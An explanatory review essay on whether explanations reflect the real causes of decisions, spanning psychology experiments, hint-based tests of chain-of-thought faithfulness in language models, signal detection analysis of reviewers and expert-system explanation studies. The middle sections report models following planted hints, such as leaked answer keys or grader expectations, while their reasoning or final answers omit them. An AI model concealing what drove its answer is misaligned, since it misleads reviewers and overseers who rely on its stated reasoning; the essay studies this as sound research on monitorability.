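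Psychologists had already found that people misreport the causes of their judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a judgement often infer a plausible cause from the same general beliefs an outsider would use, rather than observing the actual cause.

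The stockings experiment can't show which shoppers gave a wrong reason, since some would have chosen the pair on the right anyway. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a more direct test. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of these 354 trials (13%). Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Many of the others explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Those details can't have caused the original choice. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

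Choosing between two strangers' faces is a quick decision with nothing at stake, so we can't infer from these figures how often a specialist's reasons are wrong. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people report reliably on what they are attending to while they work on a task. Reports become less reliable when someone asks for the reasons afterwards, because people then have to infer what they can't remember or never noticed. On this view, a physician who thinks aloud during a diagnosis provides good evidence of how she reached it, but she may be guessing if someone asks her months later to justify one of her rules.

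*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) draws on this psychological research to argue that experts' plausibility ratings show only that a rationale is a good one. To show that the rationale identifies the source of a decision, researchers need a test that a merely convincing story would fail.

### Planting a hint

Such tests now exist for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language model has no list of if-then rules to print, so when a user asks for a reason, it generates one the same way it generated the answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it looks like the cause of the answer, and many researchers treat it that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built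 chains of thought into their models or data treated them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

The usual test follows the same logic as changing the age of the child with the throat infection. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

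Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave this test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs. A separate language model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. The best model acknowledged it 89.9% of the time and the worst 39.7%. The kind of hint also mattered:

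| Hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor supposedly favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader supposedly expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone supposedly obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

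In nearly half the cases in which a professor's supposed opinion changed the answer, then, the reasoning presented other grounds for it. (The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It changed too few answers for a fair comparison.)

These figures are for the chain of thought, which a reviewer may never see. Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what came before. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer is unlikely to learn about the hint.

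The results change when a model has to work out the hint. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. All 11 followed simple hints to wrong answers, often without mentioning the hints. To measure this, they took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without disclosing it and subtracted the share on which it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

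They then replaced the simple hints with ones that required a calculation. For most models, the rate of following hints without disclosing them fell to about the level expected without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its reasoning almost always disclosed them. This is probably because the models could not do the calculation without writing it down. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because models ignored hints they found too hard.

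METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reached a similar result with difficult mathematics problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

That standard is lenient. In a made-up example from METR, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. This passes because the reasoning includes the steps. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue itself, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The lenient standard suits detecting that a model used a clue, but a specialist deciding whether to believe 23 needs to know that it did not come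 from solving the problem.

### What does an unmentioned hint prove?

The rates depend a good deal on the judge. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but he notes that Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025. He suggests as possible reasons that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge applied a broader standard. Redwood Research, in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, ran the test on thirty models and could not reproduce the 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1 either. Its researchers got close to 39% when they used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as much more faithful.

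In a companion study, Young (2026) classified the same 10,276 runs with three methods. Their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and he argues that faithfulness is not a single objective property that one number can capture. That is a good reason not to rank models by small differences. But *Lie to Me* reports overall rates for two methods, and even the more generous one found no acknowledgement in 17.4% of the runs.

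Redwood Research also compared hints to right answers with hints to wrong ones. All thirty models disclosed hints to wrong answers more often, with a median gap of 34 points. The median gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, who most need the disclosure when the answer is wrong. But the newest GPT models in the test rarely mentioned the hints they followed. Several companies now show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the summaries may have left out some mentions of hints.

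A deeper objection is that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't list everything that influenced a model's answer, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought were unfaithful by the hint test. When they replaced each of these chains with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had some influence on those answers.

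Their most informative experiment separated the influence of the hint from the influence of the reasoning. Let *x* be a question without a hint, *c* the reasoning that the model writes for it, and *c*ₕ the reasoning that it writes when it has seen a hint but does not mention it. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The effect that passes through the reasoning is the average, over many questions, of

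*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The researchers removed the hint from the question, kept the reasoning that the hint had shaped, and checked whether the hinted answer was still more likely than before. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the hinted answer was still more likely for all three models and all three sets of questions, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such reasoning is often not purely a post-hoc rationalisation.

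This shows that the chain of thought caused the answer and didn't just accompany it, but that gives a reviewer limited reassurance because the hint shaped the reasoning. The reviewer reads an argument for the hinted option and cannot know that the argument would have been different without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that a single chain of thought, which is all a reviewer normally reads, is often just incomplete. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in attached data or in marks beside the options.

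Other tests don't depend on whether the explanation mentions the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses one that checks whether an explanation helps an independent predictor forecast the model's answer to a related question. A reviewer could try this informally. If a system says it avoided tetracycline because of resistance, the reviewer should be able to predict its advice for an adult with the same infection. Such tests are harder to apply to language models than to MYCIN, because the same language model can give different explanations on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not good evidence of faithfulness, and that existing tests don't suit the explanations that models give of themselves. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared automatic measures of unfaithfulness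 with human judgements of individual chains of thought, and found that the measures failed on questions the models had answered wrongly.

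## How can undue acceptance be told apart from better judgement?

If reviewers approve more of a system's answers when they see reasons, the reasons may have helped them recognise right answers, made them readier to accept any answer, or both. An unchanged approval rate is just as ambiguous. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people accepted 57.3% of answers both when they saw no reason and when they saw arguments for and against each answer. But with the arguments, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

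### The basic experiment

To tell undue acceptance from better judgement, an experimenter shows reviewers the same answers with and without reasons, and includes some wrong answers. If every answer were right, a reviewer who accepted everything would get a perfect score. The answers have to stay the same because a language model that writes out its reasoning first may reach a different answer. Any change in the reviewers' verdicts could then come from the answers instead of the reasons.

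Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran this experiment with 14 AI models as the reviewers. The models judged answers to 180 questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The answers to 96 of the questions were wrong. When the answers came with no justification, the models on average accepted 76.7% of the right ones and 57.6% of the wrong ones. When the answers came with a short justification, the models accepted 87.4% of the right ones and 70.3% of the wrong ones.

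Cai and colleagues also tested whether extra text changes a verdict whatever its content. They gave the models either generic text unrelated to the question or reasoning from a different question. The generic text made the models slightly less likely to accept an answer, and the reasoning from a different question made them much less likely to. The increase in acceptance therefore came from support for the particular answer, not from extra text alone.

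With justifications, acceptance rose by 10.7 percentage points for right answers and 12.7 for wrong ones. The gap between these gains is a poor measure of whether the models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because raising acceptance from 88% to 98% takes a much larger change in how convincing the answers seem than raising it from 50% to 60%.

### Discriminability and criterion

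Signal detection theory offers a better scale. Psychologists first used it to study how people perceive signals such as tones, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses. The paper also describes how a speaker at the Radiological Society of North America pointed out in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some were readier than others to report a problem.

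Under the theory, each answer in a review gives the reviewer an impression of how acceptable it is. Right answers seem more acceptable on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem better than some right ones. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The reviewer accepts every answer that seems better than some threshold.

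Let H be the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong answers, which is the false acceptance rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z gives the point on a bell curve below which a given percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

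Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the curves cross. A reviewer with a negative c leans towards accepting answers, and one with a positive c leans towards rejecting them.

These invented figures show three ways in which approval could rise from 50% to 60% when half of the answers are right:

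| | H | F | All answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Reasons help reviewers recognise right answers | 90% | 30% | 60% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reasons make reviewers readier to accept anything | 79% | 41% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.29 |
| Reasons also make it harder to tell answers apart | 72% | 48% | 60% | 0.63 | −0.27 |

The criterion c falls in all three cases, even when reviewers accept no more wrong answers than before. A fall in c therefore does not prove harm, so an evaluator also has to look at d′ and F.

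How low c can reasonably go depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for them, and gives a rule for the best threshold. A checker should query an answer if the evidence is at least β times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, where

β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [what is at stake in a right answer / what is at stake in a wrong one].

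The stake in a right answer is the value of leaving it alone plus the cost of querying it needlessly. The stake in a wrong one is the value of catching it plus the cost of missing it. Suppose nine answers in ten are right, but the stake in a wrong answer is 20 times as large. Then β is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45, and the checker should query some answers even though the evidence moderately favours them. (That work counts a corrected error as a hit, as befits a test of error-catching, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

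The formulas assume that both curves are normal distributions with the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful and can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts. To test it, reviewers would have to rate answers on a scale. If either assumption fails, d′ can change even when only the reviewers' readiness to accept has changed.

Small tests can also produce acceptance rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several remedies. One, which they say works reasonably well, is to add one half to the number of answers accepted and one to the number shown. In the invented review of ten cases, reasons raised acceptance from five to six of the six right answers and from one to three of the four wrong ones. With the correction applied to both conditions, reasons lowered d′ from 1.32 to 0.94 and c from −0.13 to −0.99. Those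 reviewers became much more willing to accept answers and somewhat worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, though ten cases are far too few to trust either figure.

### A worked example

Palod and colleagues wanted to test people who could follow a technical explanation but not easily check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, all from the language model DeepSeek R1. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

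The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- DeepSeek R1's full chain of thought;
- a summary of that chain of thought by another model;
- a one-sided reason, which a third model wrote afterwards to explain why the answer was correct;
- a two-sided reason, in which the third model argued both that the answer might be correct and that it might be incorrect.

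The paper reports precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is H. Because half of the answers were wrong, precision equals H / (H + F), and so

F = H × (1 − precision) / precision.

With the answer alone, for example, F is 60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%. Doing the same for each condition, and rounding only at the end, gives:

| What participants saw | Precision | H | F | d′ | c |
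|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided reason | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided reason | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full chain of thought | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |

Half the answers were wrong, and accepting a wrong answer cost the same 25 cents as rejecting a right one, so the best criterion was 0, meaning no bias toward accepting or rejecting. All five groups accepted answers too readily, and the groups that saw the one-sided reason or the full chain of thought did so the most.

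### Were the one-sided reasons only persuasive?

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided reasons are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided reasons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are stronger evidence that the first two kinds of explanation persuade people than that they fail to inform them.

If one-sided reasons had only made people readier to accept answers, c would have fallen to −0.44 while d′ stayed at 0.19. Participants would then have accepted about 71% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones. They actually accepted 75% and 58%, so they did better on both than persuasion alone would have produced. Participants who saw the full chain of thought had the highest d′. They gave correct verdicts 60.4% of the time, as did those who saw two-sided reasons, but the two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers.

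People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw the two-sided reason than when they saw the answer alone. The summary of the chain of thought had the same effect, though a smaller one, even though the paper describes the two-sided reason as the only one that did.

The experiment was too small to establish that one-sided reasons are informative. The table includes fewer than 100 verdicts from each group on right answers, and fewer than 100 on wrong ones. Even if these verdicts were independent, the rise in d′ from 0.19 to 0.46 would have a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. The fall of 0.26 in c would have a margin of about 0.26, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

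The verdicts were not fully independent either, since each person gave eight of them. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and two of those had wrong answers. About half of every value of F therefore comes from the same two wrong answers, so a single unusually convincing reason could have shifted F noticeably. Pooling people is also a simplification, which Stanislaw and Todorov recommend only for people with similar discriminability and bias.

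The paper's tests give their clearest evidence on one-sided versus two-sided reasons. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided reason as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). But this doesn't show that a one-sided reason is worse than no reason. The evidence that two-sided reasons are better than no reason is mixed. They improved accuracy in the regression (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison put the improvement at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

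Seeing reasons both for and against an answer plausibly helps. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the case against its answer listed slips someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. A reader could reasonably infer from such vague objections that there was no mistake to find. If wrong answers attracted more specific objections, participants could have used the difference, but Palod and colleagues did not test this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a related experiment in which users who highly trusted an AI saw reasons why it might be wrong. The hypothesis was that this would reduce over-reliance without an equal increase in under-reliance. That is a sensible standard, because people made suspicious of everything would also accept fewer wrong answers.

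Participants were poor judges of which reasons told them how the system worked. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided reason had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the full chain of thought, which the answering model had produced on the way to its answer, in only 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

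The participants were not specialists and did little better than guessing when they saw only the answer, so almost any relevant information could have improved their judgement. A specialist who can already spot most of the wrong answers has less to gain from an explanation, and has more correct judgements that it could overturn.

### False trust

Palod and colleagues use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. They report that chains of thought and one-sided reasons increased it, but in their results it was 47.3% with the answer alone and lower with every kind of reason. With the one-sided reason it was 43.9%, even though participants accepted more wrong answers than with the answer alone.

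The explanation is that false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. If *w* is the share of all answers that are wrong,

false trust = *w*F / [*w*F + (1 − *w*)H].

The paper also gives acceptance rates from a slightly larger set of verdicts. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, participants who saw only the answers accepted about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 54 of the 114 accepted answers, or 47%, were wrong. Those who saw the one-sided reason accepted 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so 58 of 132, or 44%, were wrong. The share fell because they accepted only four more wrong answers but 14 more right ones.

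False trust is useful for finding out how many approved answers are bad, but it is a poor measure of how well a review stops errors. In this experiment, a participant who accepted every answer would have let through every mistake, yet their false trust would have been 50%, barely worse than that of the group that saw only the answers.

### Do other experiments find a shift in the criterion?

The 14 AI models tested by Cai and colleagues are a clearer case of readier acceptance. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average, and 12 of the 14 models shifted in that direction. The average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy reflected little of the change. It fell by less than two percentage points, because the models accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

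In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Compared with no AI help, an AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between conditions. But c in this experiment measured how ready people were to say that the theme was present, not how ready they were to agree with the AI, which could also recommend answering that it was absent.

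Explanations do not always have this effect. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 50,000 decisions from 16 conditions in which people received explanations or other information about an AI's advice. It counted following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, and found no clear overall pattern in either d′ (how well people told right advice from wrong) or c (how readily they followed advice in general). Several of the conditions used highlighted words or heatmaps, so the result may not apply to fluent written arguments.

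d′ also depends on the choice of questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a language model's answers without explanations or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones (78.2% against 67.2%), which gives a d′ of about −0.33. The researchers attribute this to having selected questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study. A low d′ may therefore reflect hard questions, so evaluators can't judge the effect of reasons by comparing d′ across studies with different questions.

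## Did explanations make professionals accept wrong advice from expert systems?

Developers expected explanations to make users of expert systems more willing to follow good advice and better able to reject bad advice. From the early 1990s, researchers tested explanations on auditors, loan officers and other professionals, and found that the explanations changed people's judgements. But most of the experiments measured how much people agreed with the system, or how close their answers came to those of the experts whose knowledge it contained. Neither measure shows whether an explanation led anyone to accept wrong advice.

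### What convinced the auditors

In Ye and Johnson's experiment, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system gave three types of explanation, which they called trace, justification and strategy. Suppose a system of this kind concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover customers who never pay. The three types might then look like this (the wordings are invented):

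- Trace: "Overdue accounts rose from 10% to 18% of the total, and the reserve did not change. If overdue accounts rise and the reserve does not, the reserve may be too small."
- Justification: "Customers who pay late are more likely never to pay, so a rise in overdue accounts usually leads to larger losses."
- Strategy: "The system examines the customers' accounts first, and considers the state of the economy only if the accounts leave the matter open."

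Justifications and strategy explanations supply roughly what Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rule traces. Ye and Johnson found that justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most. This fits Clancey's view that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already accept. For example, an auditor who reads the justification that late payers often default has probably believed this for years and only has to agree.

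As in the meningitis case, the answer could be wrong even if the reason was true, for example if an insurer had promised to cover the overdue accounts and the system had no record of it.

Whether a change in belief helps or harms depends on how often the conclusions are right. Suppose justifications raise an auditor's confidence in every conclusion from 60% to 80%. A common way to score confidence is to square its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a right conclusion and 0 for a wrong one. The auditor's penalty then falls by 0.12 on each right conclusion, from 0.16 to 0.04, and rises by 0.28 on each wrong one, from 0.36 to 0.64. The average penalty falls only if more than 70% of the conclusions are right. Ye and Johnson's main result is a change in belief, which could be helpful or harmful by this measure.

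They expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions are important and hard to check. A persuasive explanation could do the most harm there, because the mistake may never be discovered. That harm is also hard to measure, because the experimenter needs to know which conclusions are wrong.

Ye described an experiment with ten expert and ten novice auditors in a separate paper. Both papers had 20 participants, who may well be the same people, so it would be unwise to count the papers as independent confirmations.

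The title of another paper, *The explanation facility and the explanation effect*, in *Expert Systems with Applications*, links expert systems to the psychological finding that people who think through how something could be true tend to become more confident that it is true. An expert system's explanation might have this effect on a user who reads it to check the advice. The user would follow the argument, find that it makes sense, and agree more with the advice instead of checking it more closely.

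### Why loan officers were harder to move than students

Nah's *An experimental study of the effects of the use of an expert support system* (1997) compared having explanations with having none, whereas Ye and Johnson compared kinds of explanation. Groups of experts and novices made financial analysis decisions with no system, a system that gave only its analyses, or one that also gave explanations. Explanations increased trust in the system, although the experts were harder to persuade than the novices. Explanations also helped pass the system's knowledge on to the novices, who needed both the analyses and the explanations.

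*Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) describes the comparison between experts and novices in detail. The experts were 18 professionals from two large financial institutions who regularly decided on commercial loans. The novices were 27 business students with considerable accounting training. Everyone received five years of financial statements from Canacom, a fictional company seeking a loan, and gave ratings from 1 to 10 for six aspects of its condition, such as its ability to pay its debts and the quality of its management.

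They first did this alone, then worked in groups of three with a simulated expert system called FINALYZER. It offered explanations of why its conclusions mattered, how it had reached them, and how they fitted into the whole analysis. An operator worked the mouse at the group's request, so that no member could control what the others saw. Each group agreed on six ratings, and its members then rated the company alone again.

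The researchers scored each group by adding up the distances between its six ratings and those of the six senior analysts whose knowledge had gone into FINALYZER. Judging by the average of their members' first ratings, the students' and professionals' groups started at about the same distance from the analysts. The students' groups then moved 4.3 points closer and ended 4.9 points away, or about 0.8 points per question. The professionals' groups moved 1.7 points closer, a change that was not quite statistically significant, and ended 6.8 points away, or about 1.1 points per question.

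FINALYZER gave no advice that the study counted as wrong, so this result doesn't show that expertise protects people from being persuaded by wrong advice. The system's analyses agreed with the six analysts' ratings, which the researchers treated as the correct answers. By definition, participants became more accurate if they moved towards the system's view and less accurate if they resisted it. If the analysts had misjudged Canacom, the students would have adopted the mistake and received a better score for it.

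One professional objected when FINALYZER concluded that the company was deliberately accepting lower sales from its assets in return for higher profit margins. "I think that's a dangerous conclusion," the professional said, pointing out that the margins might be high for some unrelated reason, such as a better computer, while the low sales might simply be the result of bad management. The system's explanation was plausible, but the professional had noticed that the figures didn't establish it. Yet if taking this objection seriously moved a group's ratings away from the analysts' ratings, the group would score worse on the researchers' scale.

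Nah and Benbasat attribute the professionals' resistance partly to critical reading and partly to their investment in their own opinions. The ratings can't separate the two. After the discussion, the professionals also agreed less with their colleagues than the students did with theirs, which either reason could explain.

In the same paper, Nah and Benbasat report that their earlier work, from 2000, found that explanations, more than the analyses themselves, were mainly responsible for the shift in groups' judgements. This is the closest the research on FINALYZER comes to showing the bias, because the explanations had an effect beyond that of the advice. The advice was sound, so the effect was an improvement. Equally fluent explanations of unsound advice would probably also have moved people, but the experiment can't show by how much because it tested only good advice.

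Professionals are sometimes easier to persuade. In a larger experiment, 146 insolvency professionals, from staff to partners, worked on a complex case with a fully functioning expert system. They were more likely to follow its recommendation when explanations were available. The experts among them followed it more closely the more they used the explanations that came after the recommendation. Some of these experts may have read the explanations because they were already inclined to agree, and their adherence doesn't show whether the recommendation was right.

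### When do professionals ask for an explanation?

FINALYZER's users, like MYCIN's, saw an explanation only if they asked for one. An explanation can sway only reviewers who read it, so it matters when professionals ask.

In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (Dhaliwal, 1993), 80 experts and novices used an expert system to make financial analysis judgements. They asked for more explanations when they partly agreed with the system than when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all. Experts and novices asked for about the same proportion of explanations, but for different types.

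Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The Use of Explanations in Knowledge-Based Systems*, studied why users made such requests by having them think aloud as they worked. Users asked for an explanation mostly when something in the system's output seemed odd and they had trouble understanding it. Thinking aloud provides better evidence than asking users afterwards, for the reasons Ericsson and Simon gave.

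Together, these findings suggest that explanations on request have the most influence on doubtful cases, because reviewers don't ask about wrong answers that look normal. The reviewer who thought "ceftriaxone alone" was a standard prescription for meningitis would not have typed WHY, so the explanation could have neither misled nor corrected him. A reviewer who hesitated would have asked, and would have read the system's best case for the answer while still undecided. A plausible explanation might then have removed a justified doubt, though a weak one might have confirmed it. The protocols show why people asked for explanations, but not how often the explanations persuaded them to drop a justified doubt.

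*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, compared explanations that appear automatically with explanations that users have to request. It found signs that having to press even a single key can affect whether users look at an explanation. It also found that users' opinions of a system depended heavily on whether it gave justifications. Justifications even improved ratings of how easy the system was to use, though they have no obvious effect on ease of use. A reviewer's approval of a system with justifications may therefore reflect a good general impression of the system as well as a judgement of its answers.

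Professionals and students also asked for different explanations. In *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), Mao had 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students work on a realistic problem in financial analysis. The professionals asked how something was done more often than the students did, and asked less often why it mattered or how it fitted into the overall strategy. A rule trace answers questions about how the system reached a conclusion. Yet in Ye and Johnson's experiment, justifications persuaded the auditors most. The two studies' categories of explanation don't match exactly, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the explanations that professionals choose for checking a system may not be the ones that most change their minds.

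Some of this research attributes better judgement to explanations. Mao found that people made more accurate decisions when links in the text gave them easy access to background on the financial concepts. Dhaliwal found that accuracy improved with greater use of explanations given after the system's conclusions. General explanations of concepts given beforehand did not improve accuracy, but people who used more of them thought them more useful. As in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people were poor judges of which explanations had helped them.

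*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (Gregor, 2001) tested 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when they had to solve a problem jointly with the system, and those who used more explanations performed better. This link may exist only because careful people both read more explanations and solve more problems.

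These results count against the idea that explanations only make people more likely to agree. But accuracy in this research can mean closeness to the experts whose knowledge the system uses. For example, Nah and Benbasat describe a 2001 paper by Mao and Benbasat in which the novices asked for more factual explanations, were influenced more by the system, and made decisions closer to those of the source experts. They also mention that Mao and Benbasat used FINALYZER, which came from Dhaliwal's experiment. Much of what is known about how professionals use explanations therefore comes from versions of one simulated program, whose designers had good reason to trust its advice.

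### The same argument from a person and from a computer

People may also find an explanation convincing because it comes from an expert system. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. Given the same argument, people thought the expert systems were more objective and rational than the human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and took the form of if-then rules.

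That second result is relevant to rule traces. A trace is a useful record of what the program did, but its form may also make a hard question look as if it could be answered mechanically. Someone who thinks a problem is easy has less reason to work it out independently.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) goes further than Dijkstra and colleagues in describing this experiment. In its account, people working on logic problems were more likely to agree with an argument attributed to an expert system than with the same argument attributed to a person. Dijkstra and colleagues summarise the result by how objective and rational the adviser seemed, and a person can think an adviser perfectly objective and still reject the advice.

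MYCIN's developers suspected the opposite bias, against advice from computers. Both biases may exist, since people may worry that a computer will misjudge a patient's condition, but a logic problem involves no patient. Logg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task, so an evaluator can't assume in advance that people will favor or distrust the computer.

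### Experiments with wrong advice

Dijkstra then tested wrong advice directly in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999). Of 71 people, 36 agreed with the system's incorrect advice every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. If everyone saw the same number of wrong answers, the false acceptance rate was at least about 51% (36/71).

Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, thought the cases were easier, and remembered less when questioned afterwards. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system. He based this on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that distinguishes between weighing an argument and relying on cues such as the status of its source.

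The experiment is strong evidence that people accept wrong advice from expert systems, but weaker evidence about why. Dijkstra grouped people by what they did rather than at random, so the difference in effort may not have caused the difference in agreement. A person who suspects a mistake has to go back over the case, which would raise their effort, improve their memory of the advice and make the case seem harder, even if they had at first read no more carefully than anyone else.

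If Dijkstra is right, he also found a different failure from the one in the meningitis example. The reviewer who approved the ceftriaxone read the reason closely, agreed with each sentence, and would probably have done well on a memory test. Dijkstra's trusting users barely took in what the system told them, so its arguments can't have done much to persuade them. For such users, a longer or better argument might make no difference, or its mere presence might be reassuring. Dijkstra also investigated what made people more or less likely to agree, but his main comparison, between those who agreed and those who didn't, can't settle which of these is true.

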